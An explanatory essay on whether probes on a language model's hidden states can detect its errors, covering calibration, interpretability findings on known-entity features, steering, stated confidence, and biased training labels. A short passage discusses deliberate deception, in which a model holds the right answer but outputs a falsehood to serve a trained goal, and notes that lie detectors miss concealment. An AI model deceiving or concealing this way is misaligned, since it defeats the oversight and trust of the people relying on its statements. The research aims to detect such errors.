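# Whether a language model's internal states reveal its errors, and whether that matters more than correcting biased labels

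## Unreliable output, internal states and biased labels

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they produce falsehoods in the same fluent prose as facts. This is partly because developers tune them on labels, which are judgements by people or other models about which answers are right or good, and some of those judgements are wrong in consistent ways. One remedy is to correct the labels. Other research examines the model's internal states, the numbers it computes before it outputs a word, for signs that the coming answer is wrong. Researchers disagree about how usable those signs are, and about whether reading them does more good than correcting the labels.

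For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a wrong title, and they dated the dissertation 2002, 2005 and 2007 instead of 2001.

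Those tests date from May 2025, but newer chatbots still make errors on important questions. Millions of Americans now turn to chatbots for election information, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services before the US midterms of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives the interim results. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Some of those errors were harmless, but 5.9% of all the logistics answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

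### From text to hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens rather than directly as letters or words. Tokens are short strings from a fixed list of perhaps a hundred thousand, so the word DEEPSEEK, for example, may become D/EEP/SEE/K. The model converts each token into a list of numbers that it learned in training, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each list, and a small network then processes each list separately and adds its result. Because each layer adds to the lists instead of overwriting them, the lists at the twentieth layer include what the previous nineteen added.

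A hidden state is the list of numbers a language model computes at one layer for one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and each hidden state contains 7,168 numbers. A ten-token answer therefore produces 610 hidden states, or more than four million numbers, none of which the user sees.

Words come in only at the end. The model multiplies the final hidden state of the latest token by a large matrix, which yields one score z for every token in its list, and converts the scores into probabilities:

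p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. Nearly all the probability should fall on one date for a famous person's birthday, but it may be spread over dozens of dates for an obscure person's. The software picks one anyway, and the user sees a single date, stated confidently, without seeing how the probability was spread.

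Someone with access to the token probabilities could see it, though, and so could a user who asked three times and got three different dates. Output-side information is everything that people can learn without looking inside the model, namely the prompt, the text, the token probabilities and repeated samples. An error signal is information in the hidden states that predicts that the output is wrong. The two can overlap almost completely, and much of the dispute is about how much they do.

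### Probes, and how to score them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. Here the property is error. The simplest and commonest version is the linear probe:

p(error) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

In this formula, h is the hidden state at the researcher's chosen layer and token, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight, and adding b shifts that sum up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the total x into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

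To fit w and b, researchers collect a batch of the model's answers, mark each one right or wrong, record the corresponding hidden states, and adjust w and b until the predicted probabilities match the marks as closely as possible. The language model itself is not changed. Because a probe has thousands of weights, it can also fit chance patterns in the batch, so a fair test uses answers that were not used to fit it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) repeats a warning from the older probing literature that a probe may decode a property from the hidden states even though the model does not use that property to produce its answer.

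A probe outputs a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which that score counts as a warning. A lower threshold flags more bad answers but also more good ones. A detector's true-positive rate is the share of bad answers it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of good answers it flags. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

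Suppose a probe gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers the scores 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.5. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher, so here it is five out of six, or 0.83. A threshold of 0.45 would flag two of the three wrong answers and one of the two right ones.

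A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare errors are. Across all the election questions in the test that Gardner describes, about 5% of answers contained a clear factual error. At that rate, a detector that flagged 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones would flag 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones in every thousand, so more than four in five warnings would be false.

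### Four kinds of bad output

A chatbot's falsehoods are usually called hallucinations, which OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". This definition describes only the output. A detector that uses hidden states also depends on what caused the falsehood, because different causes may leave different traces in those states, and some may leave none.

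Kalai's three birthdays are a pure case of fabrication, also called confabulation, in which a model makes a specific claim without knowledge to support it. Cleaner data would not eliminate fabrication, because it can arise without bad labels. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for base models, which are trained only to predict text. Even if the training text contains no errors, such a model will get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate of roughly at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, and later tuning can teach a model to reply "I don't know" instead.

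A learned misconception is a false claim that the model states consistently because its training data or its raters favoured it. Large text collections contain many factual errors and conspiracy theories, and base models reproduce some of them. Tuning on human judgements removes some of these and can add others. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) notes that models may come to imitate mistakes a human would make, or to generate false claims that humans would rate highly. Repeating the question does not expose a misconception, because the model gives the same answer each time. Hidden states may not help much either. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, and a model also recalls falsehoods it has learned well.

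In a reasoning slip, the model has what it needs but makes a mistake while working out the answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, one. Errors in tool use are also slips, as when a model that can run searches or programs calls the wrong tool or misreads the result. Because a slip happens at a particular step, a detector might be able to find that step as well as flag the answer as wrong.

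Deliberate deception differs from other errors because the model has the right answer in some usable form but outputs a falsehood to serve an instruction or a goal instilled by training. A fabricating model lacks the right answer, so there is no strong reason to expect a probe for fabrication to detect deception, or the reverse. Even a perfect lie detector would miss some concealment. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, points out in its work on such detectors that they score only assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

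These kinds of error overlap. A chatbot that gives the registration deadline from the last election is repeating something that was once true, perhaps from its training data or from an old web page it has just retrieved. This is closer to a learned misconception than to a fabrication, though no rater caused it. The 13.9% figure for voting answers includes both such cases and plain errors, so it is not a rate of fabrication.

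### Label noise and label bias

Label noise means random mistakes in training labels, which tend to cancel out as more labels are added. If each labeller is independently wrong 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of three labellers is wrong 22% of the time and a majority of eleven is wrong 8% of the time.

Biased labels err in the same direction on the same kind of case, so collecting more of them does not cancel the errors. If 60% of labellers share a mistaken belief about the question, a majority vote of three labellers is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is wrong 75% of the time.

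Survey researchers and psychometricians have long made this distinction. Their measurement models split each response's deviation from the true value into a systematic part and a random part. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies this approach to the labelling of training data. Machine learning researchers use the term "bias" more loosely. For example, *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) counts unequal error rates across subgroups as labelling bias, so a group whose labels contain more errors has biased labels even if the errors within it are random. Under the narrower definition above, those random errors are noise, and extra labels would still help.

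RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents used to train and test document classifiers, is a real case of the narrower kind. Nobody had defined the boundaries between its document categories. According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), the resulting errors are frequent and run in the same direction in all three portions of the data, so a model trained on the collection learns the mistaken convention and becomes confident in the wrong labels. Software that looks for label errors by checking where a model disagrees with its labels then misses them, which is one reason label bias is hard to correct.

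### The argument in four premises

The argument for examining a model's internal states before correcting biased labels draws on separate research on probing, labelling and the oversight of AI systems. It is reconstructed here from that research and is not any one author's thesis.

1. Language models carry an error signal.
2. A probe can read that signal, and the reading adds to what output-side information already shows.
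3. Researchers can train the probe without passing on to it the bias of the labels.
4. Reading the signal helps before anyone has repaired the labels.

The existence of an error signal is the easiest claim to accept. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) and other studies report that internal states encode information about the truthfulness of the output. Models that decline to answer provide indirect evidence. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini did give, 46% were right, against 24% for o4-mini. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but declining at random would not be expected to raise accuracy that much. Something in gpt-5-thinking-mini's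 computation was separating the questions it could answer from many of those it could not.

A language model computes its token probabilities from a hidden state, so whatever those probabilities reveal about an error is already in the hidden state. In that sense, the existence of a signal is nearly trivial, and it matters much more whether a probe adds anything. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that, in tasks where a model had to verify answers, most of the gap between what a probe decoded and what the model answered was already present in the model's output margin, which is roughly the lead of one possible answer over the other before the model gives its answer. Most of that gap came from a misplaced threshold, which the researchers could correct without access to the model's internals. If that holds widely, a company could get most of the benefit of a probe from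 probabilities it already has. The result does not cover every task, and a probe might still be useful because it takes less compute than drawing many samples.

A probe can inherit bias because it is trained on marks of right and wrong, which are labels too. If the people who mark the answers share a misconception, the probe learns to treat it as correct. Automatic marking can also introduce bias. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a probe trained on 144,000 written-out chains of reasoning, with the mark for the final answer copied to every step. Some correct answers were marked incorrect, but fixing those marks raised the detection AUROC by at most 0.004, so they had little effect on the measured result. Every answer that the grading software could not parse was also marked incorrect. Because this error is systematic, a probe could in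 principle lower its training error by learning to detect odd formatting instead of bad reasoning.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. A birthday can be checked against records, which gives accurate correctness labels regardless of what the raters of the original training data believed. A detector of fabrications can therefore avoid label bias fairly easily, at least for facts of that sort. The premise is weakest for learned misconceptions, because the labels are most likely to be wrong exactly where the model is wrong.

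The last premise is only that a detector is useful in practice while the labels are still bad. Showing that a detector is worth more than better labels would require comparing what each costs and which errors each removes. A detector can also help improve the labels. In a scheme that the research organisation FAR.AI tested in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a lie detector runs during labelling and sends suspicious responses to expensive, trusted reviewers. The choice between reading the model and repairing its training data then becomes partly a choice about how to use the reviewers' time.

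## Why a model would carry a signal of its own errors

### Pretraining rewards honest uncertainty

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. At each position the training program computes a penalty from the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

This is the log loss, also called cross-entropy. The loss is 0 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss.

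Suppose a model is predicting a person's birthday in a text, and nothing in its earlier training data makes any one of four dates more likely. If it gives each date a probability of 0.25, the loss is ln 4 = 1.39 whichever date is correct. If it instead gives one date 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the loss is 0.36 one time in four and 2.30 the other three times. The average loss is then 1.82, which is higher than with even probabilities. In general, the average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies. Pretraining therefore pushes models towards calibration, which means that about 70% of the predictions with a probability of 0.7 come true.

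Kalai and colleagues argue that training should leave a model roughly calibrated. They consider an adjustment that multiplies the probability of every response above some threshold by a factor s, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s equals the total probability the model gives those responses minus how often they actually occur. The overconfident model above puts 0.7 on a date that turns up 25% of the time, so the slope is 0.45, and lowering the 0.7 would reduce the loss. Training should bring the slope near zero in any model flexible enough to make this adjustment. Consistent with this argument, OpenAI found that the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

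The model uses the same weights for every name. It can therefore put most of its probability on one birthday for a famous person, and spread it over many dates for an obscure person, only if its hidden states differ between the two cases. That difference is an error signal, because a date drawn from the wider spread will probably be wrong.

Low log loss doesn't guarantee that a model carries a signal of every error it makes, because log loss measures only how well the model predicts its training text. If nine documents in ten give the same false date for an event, the loss is lowest when the model gives that date a probability of 0.9. Low log loss also guarantees no more signal than the token probabilities already reveal.

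### Predicting which questions a model can answer

In an influential early study at Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In one method, they sampled an answer from a model, showed the model the question and that answer, and measured the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False". With no worked examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Adding twenty examples made it much better calibrated, and showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped on short-answer tasks.

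Their other method predicted whether the model would be right before it answered. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the label from the question alone, calling this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained the model only on questions without added text.

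P(IK) depends partly on what a particular model knows, not only on how hard a question is in general. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different pretraining data, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. General difficulty can't explain why each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions it got right, because it would push both models' scores in the same direction. But the differences are only about six percentage points, so the part of P(IK) specific to one model seems to be small.

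Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model along with the extra output, so they showed that a model can learn to predict its own failures. A probe on an unmodified model would be better evidence that hidden states already contain such a prediction.

### Familiar names and a default to decline

Later work looked for the parts of the computation involved. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2, a family of open-weight Google models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone. The team asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right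 and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The top feature for known names responded to Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and the top feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The same features distinguished known from unknown names across all four kinds of name, and the ones that did so best were in the middle layers.

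Ferrando and colleagues then changed the hidden states directly, a method called steering. When they added the unknown-name direction, the chat version of the smaller Gemma model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. When they altered the weights so that no layer could add that direction, it declined far fewer than usual. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

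The features also affect recall. In later layers, certain attention operations fetch facts from the position of the name to the position where the answer begins. They attend more strongly to familiar names, and adding the unknown-name direction weakened this attention even for a name the model could answer about. Ferrando and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model, so later tuning appears to have reused an existing mechanism. The evidence is limited because the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, and because the added direction was very large, about twice as long as a typical hidden state.

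Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more interpretable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features, and traced which features influenced which on a given prompt. When the prompt was raw text with no chat formatting, Haiku filled in "pickleball" as the sport played by a person named Michael Batkin, but when the same question was put to it in a chat, it responded with an apology and gave no answer.

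The chat format appears to cause much of the difference. Features that are active on almost any chat question also activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. A familiar name like Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the model to answer. If the name is unfamiliar, the model still declines by default.

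When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the same features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

The circuit also suggests how some fabrications arise. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognized his name even though it could not supply a correct title. Suppressing those features strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The internal signal was wrong in the Karpathy case, so a detector that relied on it would probably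 have missed the error.

The circuit is only part of the explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

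### Containing a signal, using it, and being trained to give it

It takes separate evidence to show that the hidden states contain information about error, that the model uses that information, and that the developers trained the model to signal it.

A probe that predicts errors on new answers is enough to support the claim about content. To support a claim about use, researchers must change the relevant part of the hidden state without changing the question, then show that the output moves in the predicted direction and that a similar change elsewhere has no such effect. To support a claim about training, they need a record of what the developers rewarded and, ideally, a comparison of the model before and after training.

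A model can carry an error signal that doesn't affect its answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the error signal in written-out mathematical reasoning is diagnostic but not causal, after tests that included blending hidden states from correct solutions into wrong ones. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) studied models running on corrupted input. Their intermediate hidden states recorded the corruption accurately, but their stated confidence reflected only whether the output looked plausible.

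The evidence that models use such a signal is better for their stated confidence than for their answers. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence when the request for it arrives or earlier. They gave the model a question and its own earlier answer, then asked for a confidence rating. Steering the hidden state at the line break straight after the answer raised or lowered the rating, while the same intervention one token later had no effect. Attention only reaches backwards, so the hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the request for a rating, which comes after it.

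The researchers also swapped hidden states between questions. When they moved the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the confidence rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence answers produced no comparable drop. Further tests that blocked attention between chosen positions indicated that the model gathers confidence information from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it for the rating. The stored information also explained variation in the ratings that token probabilities did not. So the model uses an internal assessment of its answer when it states its confidence, although that assessment can be wrong.

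Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, mentions training data that encourages refusals in order to reduce hallucinations. This is direct evidence that the model was trained to decline to answer, which log loss alone would not imply. Such training can also change the hidden states themselves. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compared models trained to state a numerical confidence with models trained to insert a special marker when unsure. Training on numbers left the geometry of the hidden states largely intact, while training on the marker rewrote the late layers. A probe that works after marker training may be detecting a signal that the training created, so its success is weak evidence about the original model.

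### Why the signal may not reach the words

Kalai and colleagues mostly blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess among four equally likely birthdays then scores 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", but its rubric might still rank that below a response rated fair that contained fabrications.

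If developers tune models to do well on such tests, the models will guess. Training often uses the same rule. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* that a common method for training reasoning models rewards a lucky guess as much as a confident correct answer, and treats abstaining as no better than an error. Training can also worsen calibration. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning. This damage may be partly superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models looked miscalibrated after training on human preferences, but that a single adjustment to how sharply the probabilities peaked fixed most of the miscalibration.

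Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each test question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so a guess among four dates would average 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points, and declining to answer would be better. In general, answering is better than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

Incentives explain why a model guesses, and the readout hypothesis proposes how this happens inside the network. It holds that a model fabricates because the last stages of its computation fail to pass on an uncertainty signal that earlier stages contain. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small detectors on each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Detection improved up to about layer 20 of 28 and then gradually declined. They attribute the decline to the final layers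 discarding information about confidence, because predicting the next token does not require it.

This is compatible with the log-loss argument, which implies that predicting the next token requires uncertainty, because uncertainty about one token can differ from uncertainty about a whole answer. In "He was born on 3 July", the word "He" may be nearly certain while the date is a guess, so the last layer can discard information about the uncertainty of the date when the model produces "He". Still, a decline in detection is fairly weak evidence of lost information, because the late layers might hold the same information in a form that is harder for a small detector to read. Bhatnagar and colleagues also limit their claim to missing knowledge. They say their method cannot detect logical errors in reasoning or systematic errors from wrong training data, which would include learned misconceptions.

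The gap shows more directly in the confidence that models state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when asked for their confidence as a percentage, chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model trained to predict events was right 70% of the time when it stated a probability of 0.93, and 44% of the time when it stated 0.75. Estimates from a probe on its hidden states stayed close to the true frequencies across the whole range.

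In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that such overconfidence is a readout failure. In three open-weight model families, they fitted one linear probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence. The two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response, the two directions were partly opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Steering along the confidence direction moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to anywhere between 23% and 99%.

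The right angle is less striking than it sounds, and easier to dismiss than the −0.63. Hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are usually almost perpendicular, with a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Probes with perpendicular weights can also give correlated scores, because the numbers in a hidden state are correlated.

The result also does not contradict Kumaran and colleagues' findings. Miao and Ungar's confidence-only prompt asked for a rating without an answer, so the model had no finished answer to assess and no information stored after an answer to retrieve. Kumaran and colleagues asked for the rating after the answer, in a larger model whose ratings were reasonably well calibrated. A complete failure of readout therefore looks unlikely, at least in that setting. A lossy readout that varies with the model and the prompt fits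 both results better.

### Training stated confidence to match a probe

If a model has information about its errors but doesn't state it, a little training should teach it to do so. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) tested this on eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their average stated confidence was about 95–99%, although probes on most of them could separate right answers from wrong ones. The method used each model's own probe to set confidence targets, then trained a small set of additional weights to make the model state them. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91–115% of the probe's ability to separate right from wrong. At 70 billion, a two-stage version closed 66% of the gap with the probe, and only when the researchers read the probabilities of the confidence tokens instead of the stated number.

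Transplanting hidden states at the position of the confidence score reproduced most of the effect and left 83% of answers unchanged, while transplanting them in the middle of the question had no effect. This supports the view that the fault lies in routing information to the score's position, though the experiment did not identify which components cause it.

Xi and colleagues did something similar with reasoning models. When asked to name the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, Qwen3-14B answered York with a stated confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. A probe gave York a score of 0.665, so they changed the 85 to 66 in the written reasoning and after the final answer. They made the same kind of change across many examples and trained the corresponding base model on the edited examples.

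The measure of success was expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. A model that always states 90% and is right half the time has an error of 0.40. Training on the probe's scores cut the error from 0.178 to 0.024 on the kind of trivia used to fit the probe, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other factual questions. Without the changed numbers, the trained model stayed nearly as miscalibrated as the original.

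They also tried using the model's actual success rate over repeated attempts as the training target. That rate estimated the chance of being right more accurately than the probe did, but training on it produced a worse-calibrated model. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to state what its hidden states already encode, and can only memorise the rest. If so, this is further evidence that the information was there before the training. But the approach does not always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that a pre-registered attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state the consistency of its repeated answers failed, and that the training worked only with a fix devised afterwards.

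Better-calibrated statements of confidence do not make the underlying signal more precise. The York answer was wrong and still received a 66. Xi and colleagues found that their probe mainly distinguishes questions the model can answer from questions it can't, and is much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. When they used the probe to choose among several attempts at a question, it did about as well as picking the most common answer.

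## How probes detect errors and how well they do

Building an error probe is mostly a matter of collecting and marking answers. The procedure in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* is typical:

1. Collect questions with known answers. The researchers drew on ten datasets, and took 10,000 training and 10,000 test questions from each one that was large enough. One was TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.
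2. Let the model answer in its own words. They always took the most probable next token, so each question had one fixed answer.
3. Mark each answer right or wrong. For most datasets, a simple program counted an answer as right if the correct answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. They left out refusals.
4. Save the hidden states that the model computed while it processed the question and wrote the answer.
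5. Choose a layer and a token. For each token position they tried, they kept the layer whose probe did best on held-back questions.
6. Fit the probe. They used a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns.
7. Test the probe on unseen questions and compute the AUROC.

The held-back questions in step 5 matter because 32 layers and a handful of token positions give more than a hundred candidate probes. If the researchers had used the test questions to pick the best probe, its high score would have been partly luck. The marking in step 3 matters even more, because it determines what the probe detects.

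### Statements that a model reads

Much of this work goes back to Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They started with ready-made statements instead of a model's own answers. They built true sentences from tables of facts, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by substituting a value from another row, such as 34 for hydrogen's atomic number. Adding a set of scientific facts from ChatGPT brought the total to 6,084 statements on six topics.

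Azaria and Mitchell ran true and false statements through a model, saved the hidden states from five of its 32 layers, and trained a small neural network on each layer to tell the true statements from the false ones. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so the network could not succeed by memorising facts about a topic such as cities. At the best layer, the network was right 71% of the time with OPT-6.7b, an early open-weight model from Facebook, and 83% of the time with Llama 2 7B. Guessing would give 50%. OPT itself was right about 54% of the time when it was shown a few labelled examples and asked directly whether a statement was true.

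The probability a language model gives a sentence is a poor substitute for a probe's truth score, because it depends heavily on the sentence's length and wording. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" nearly 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates". The probe gave the first sentence a truth score of 0.03 and the second 0.62.

Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a model may represent the falsehood of a sentence it has just processed because this helps it predict the next words. For example, a text that says the sun orbits the Earth is likely to go on to call this an old misconception. This also explains how a model can produce an error and then have internal states that signal it. A model can begin a sentence with "Pluto is the smallest" because those words are a plausible start, and then have few true ways to finish it.

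The network did worse on text the model had written. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT generate 245 factual sentences, which three people checked on the web. The network got 60% right at the layer that had worked best on the ready-made statements, and 64% at the best layer for these sentences. Part of the problem was the threshold, as the network classified about 70% of the sentences as true when only 49% were. Resetting the threshold using some of the sentences raised the best layer's accuracy to 71% on the rest. GPT-4 got 84% on the same sentences when asked directly. None of these tests involve deception, despite the paper's title.

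### Reading the answer itself

Earlier probes often used the hidden state at the last token of a model's output. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* instead uses the hidden state at the exact answer tokens, which are the ones that would change the answer's correctness if altered. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and continues for another paragraph, the exact answer is "Hartford", and the last token could be a full stop a hundred words later. Where simple matching could not find the exact answer tokens, a language model extracted the short answer from the long one.

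This table gives the AUROC of linear probes at three positions:

| Model and dataset | End of question | Last token of response | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
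| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The gain is large in most rows, though only 0.02 for Llama on TriviaQA. Across all ten datasets, probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct at the exact answer scored from 0.75, on questions that required combining facts from supplied documents, to 0.97, on whether a film review was positive. A probe may not always be necessary. For the base version of Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the lowest token probability within the exact answer scored 0.85 and the probe scored 0.84.

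Winobias is the most relevant of the three datasets to biased training data. Each sentence mentions two professions and a pronoun, and the model has to identify which profession the pronoun refers to. Models often rely on gender stereotypes instead of the sentence's meaning, for example by assuming that "she" can't be the developer. So a probe can probably detect some errors that come from a consistent bias the model has learned, as long as the labels used to train the probe are correct.

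### Predicting the kind of error

The same researchers sampled 30 of the model's answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. A question counted as "consistently incorrect" if the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, and as "many answers" if it gave more than ten different ones. They then fitted probes to predict a question's category from the model's hidden states for a single answer.

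On trivia, the AUROC across four models was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those answered consistently incorrectly. Hidden states therefore show fairly clearly that a model is guessing, and much less clearly that it tends to repeat a particular mistake. This makes learned misconceptions harder to detect, since they would mostly fall into the consistently incorrect group. Scores for consistent errors were higher on Winobias (0.79 to 0.90) and mathematics (0.69 to 0.91). All these scores measure how well a probe sorts questions by type, not how well it tells right answers from wrong ones.

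### Choosing among sampled answers

A probe can also pick from a model's answers to the same question. Mistral-7B-Instruct was asked 30 times which town in south-east Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. The probe rated Blaenavon the most likely to be right.

Across all the mathematics problems, using the probe to choose among Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers raised accuracy from 55% to 70%, while choosing the most common answer gave 57%. On TriviaQA, the probe reached 71%, compared with 63% for the model's ordinary answer and 67% for the most common one. The gain on Winobias was two points. The base version of Mistral-7B gained nothing on TriviaQA, where the probe reached 62% and the most common answer 65%. Xi and colleagues' probe also did about as well as choosing the most common answer.

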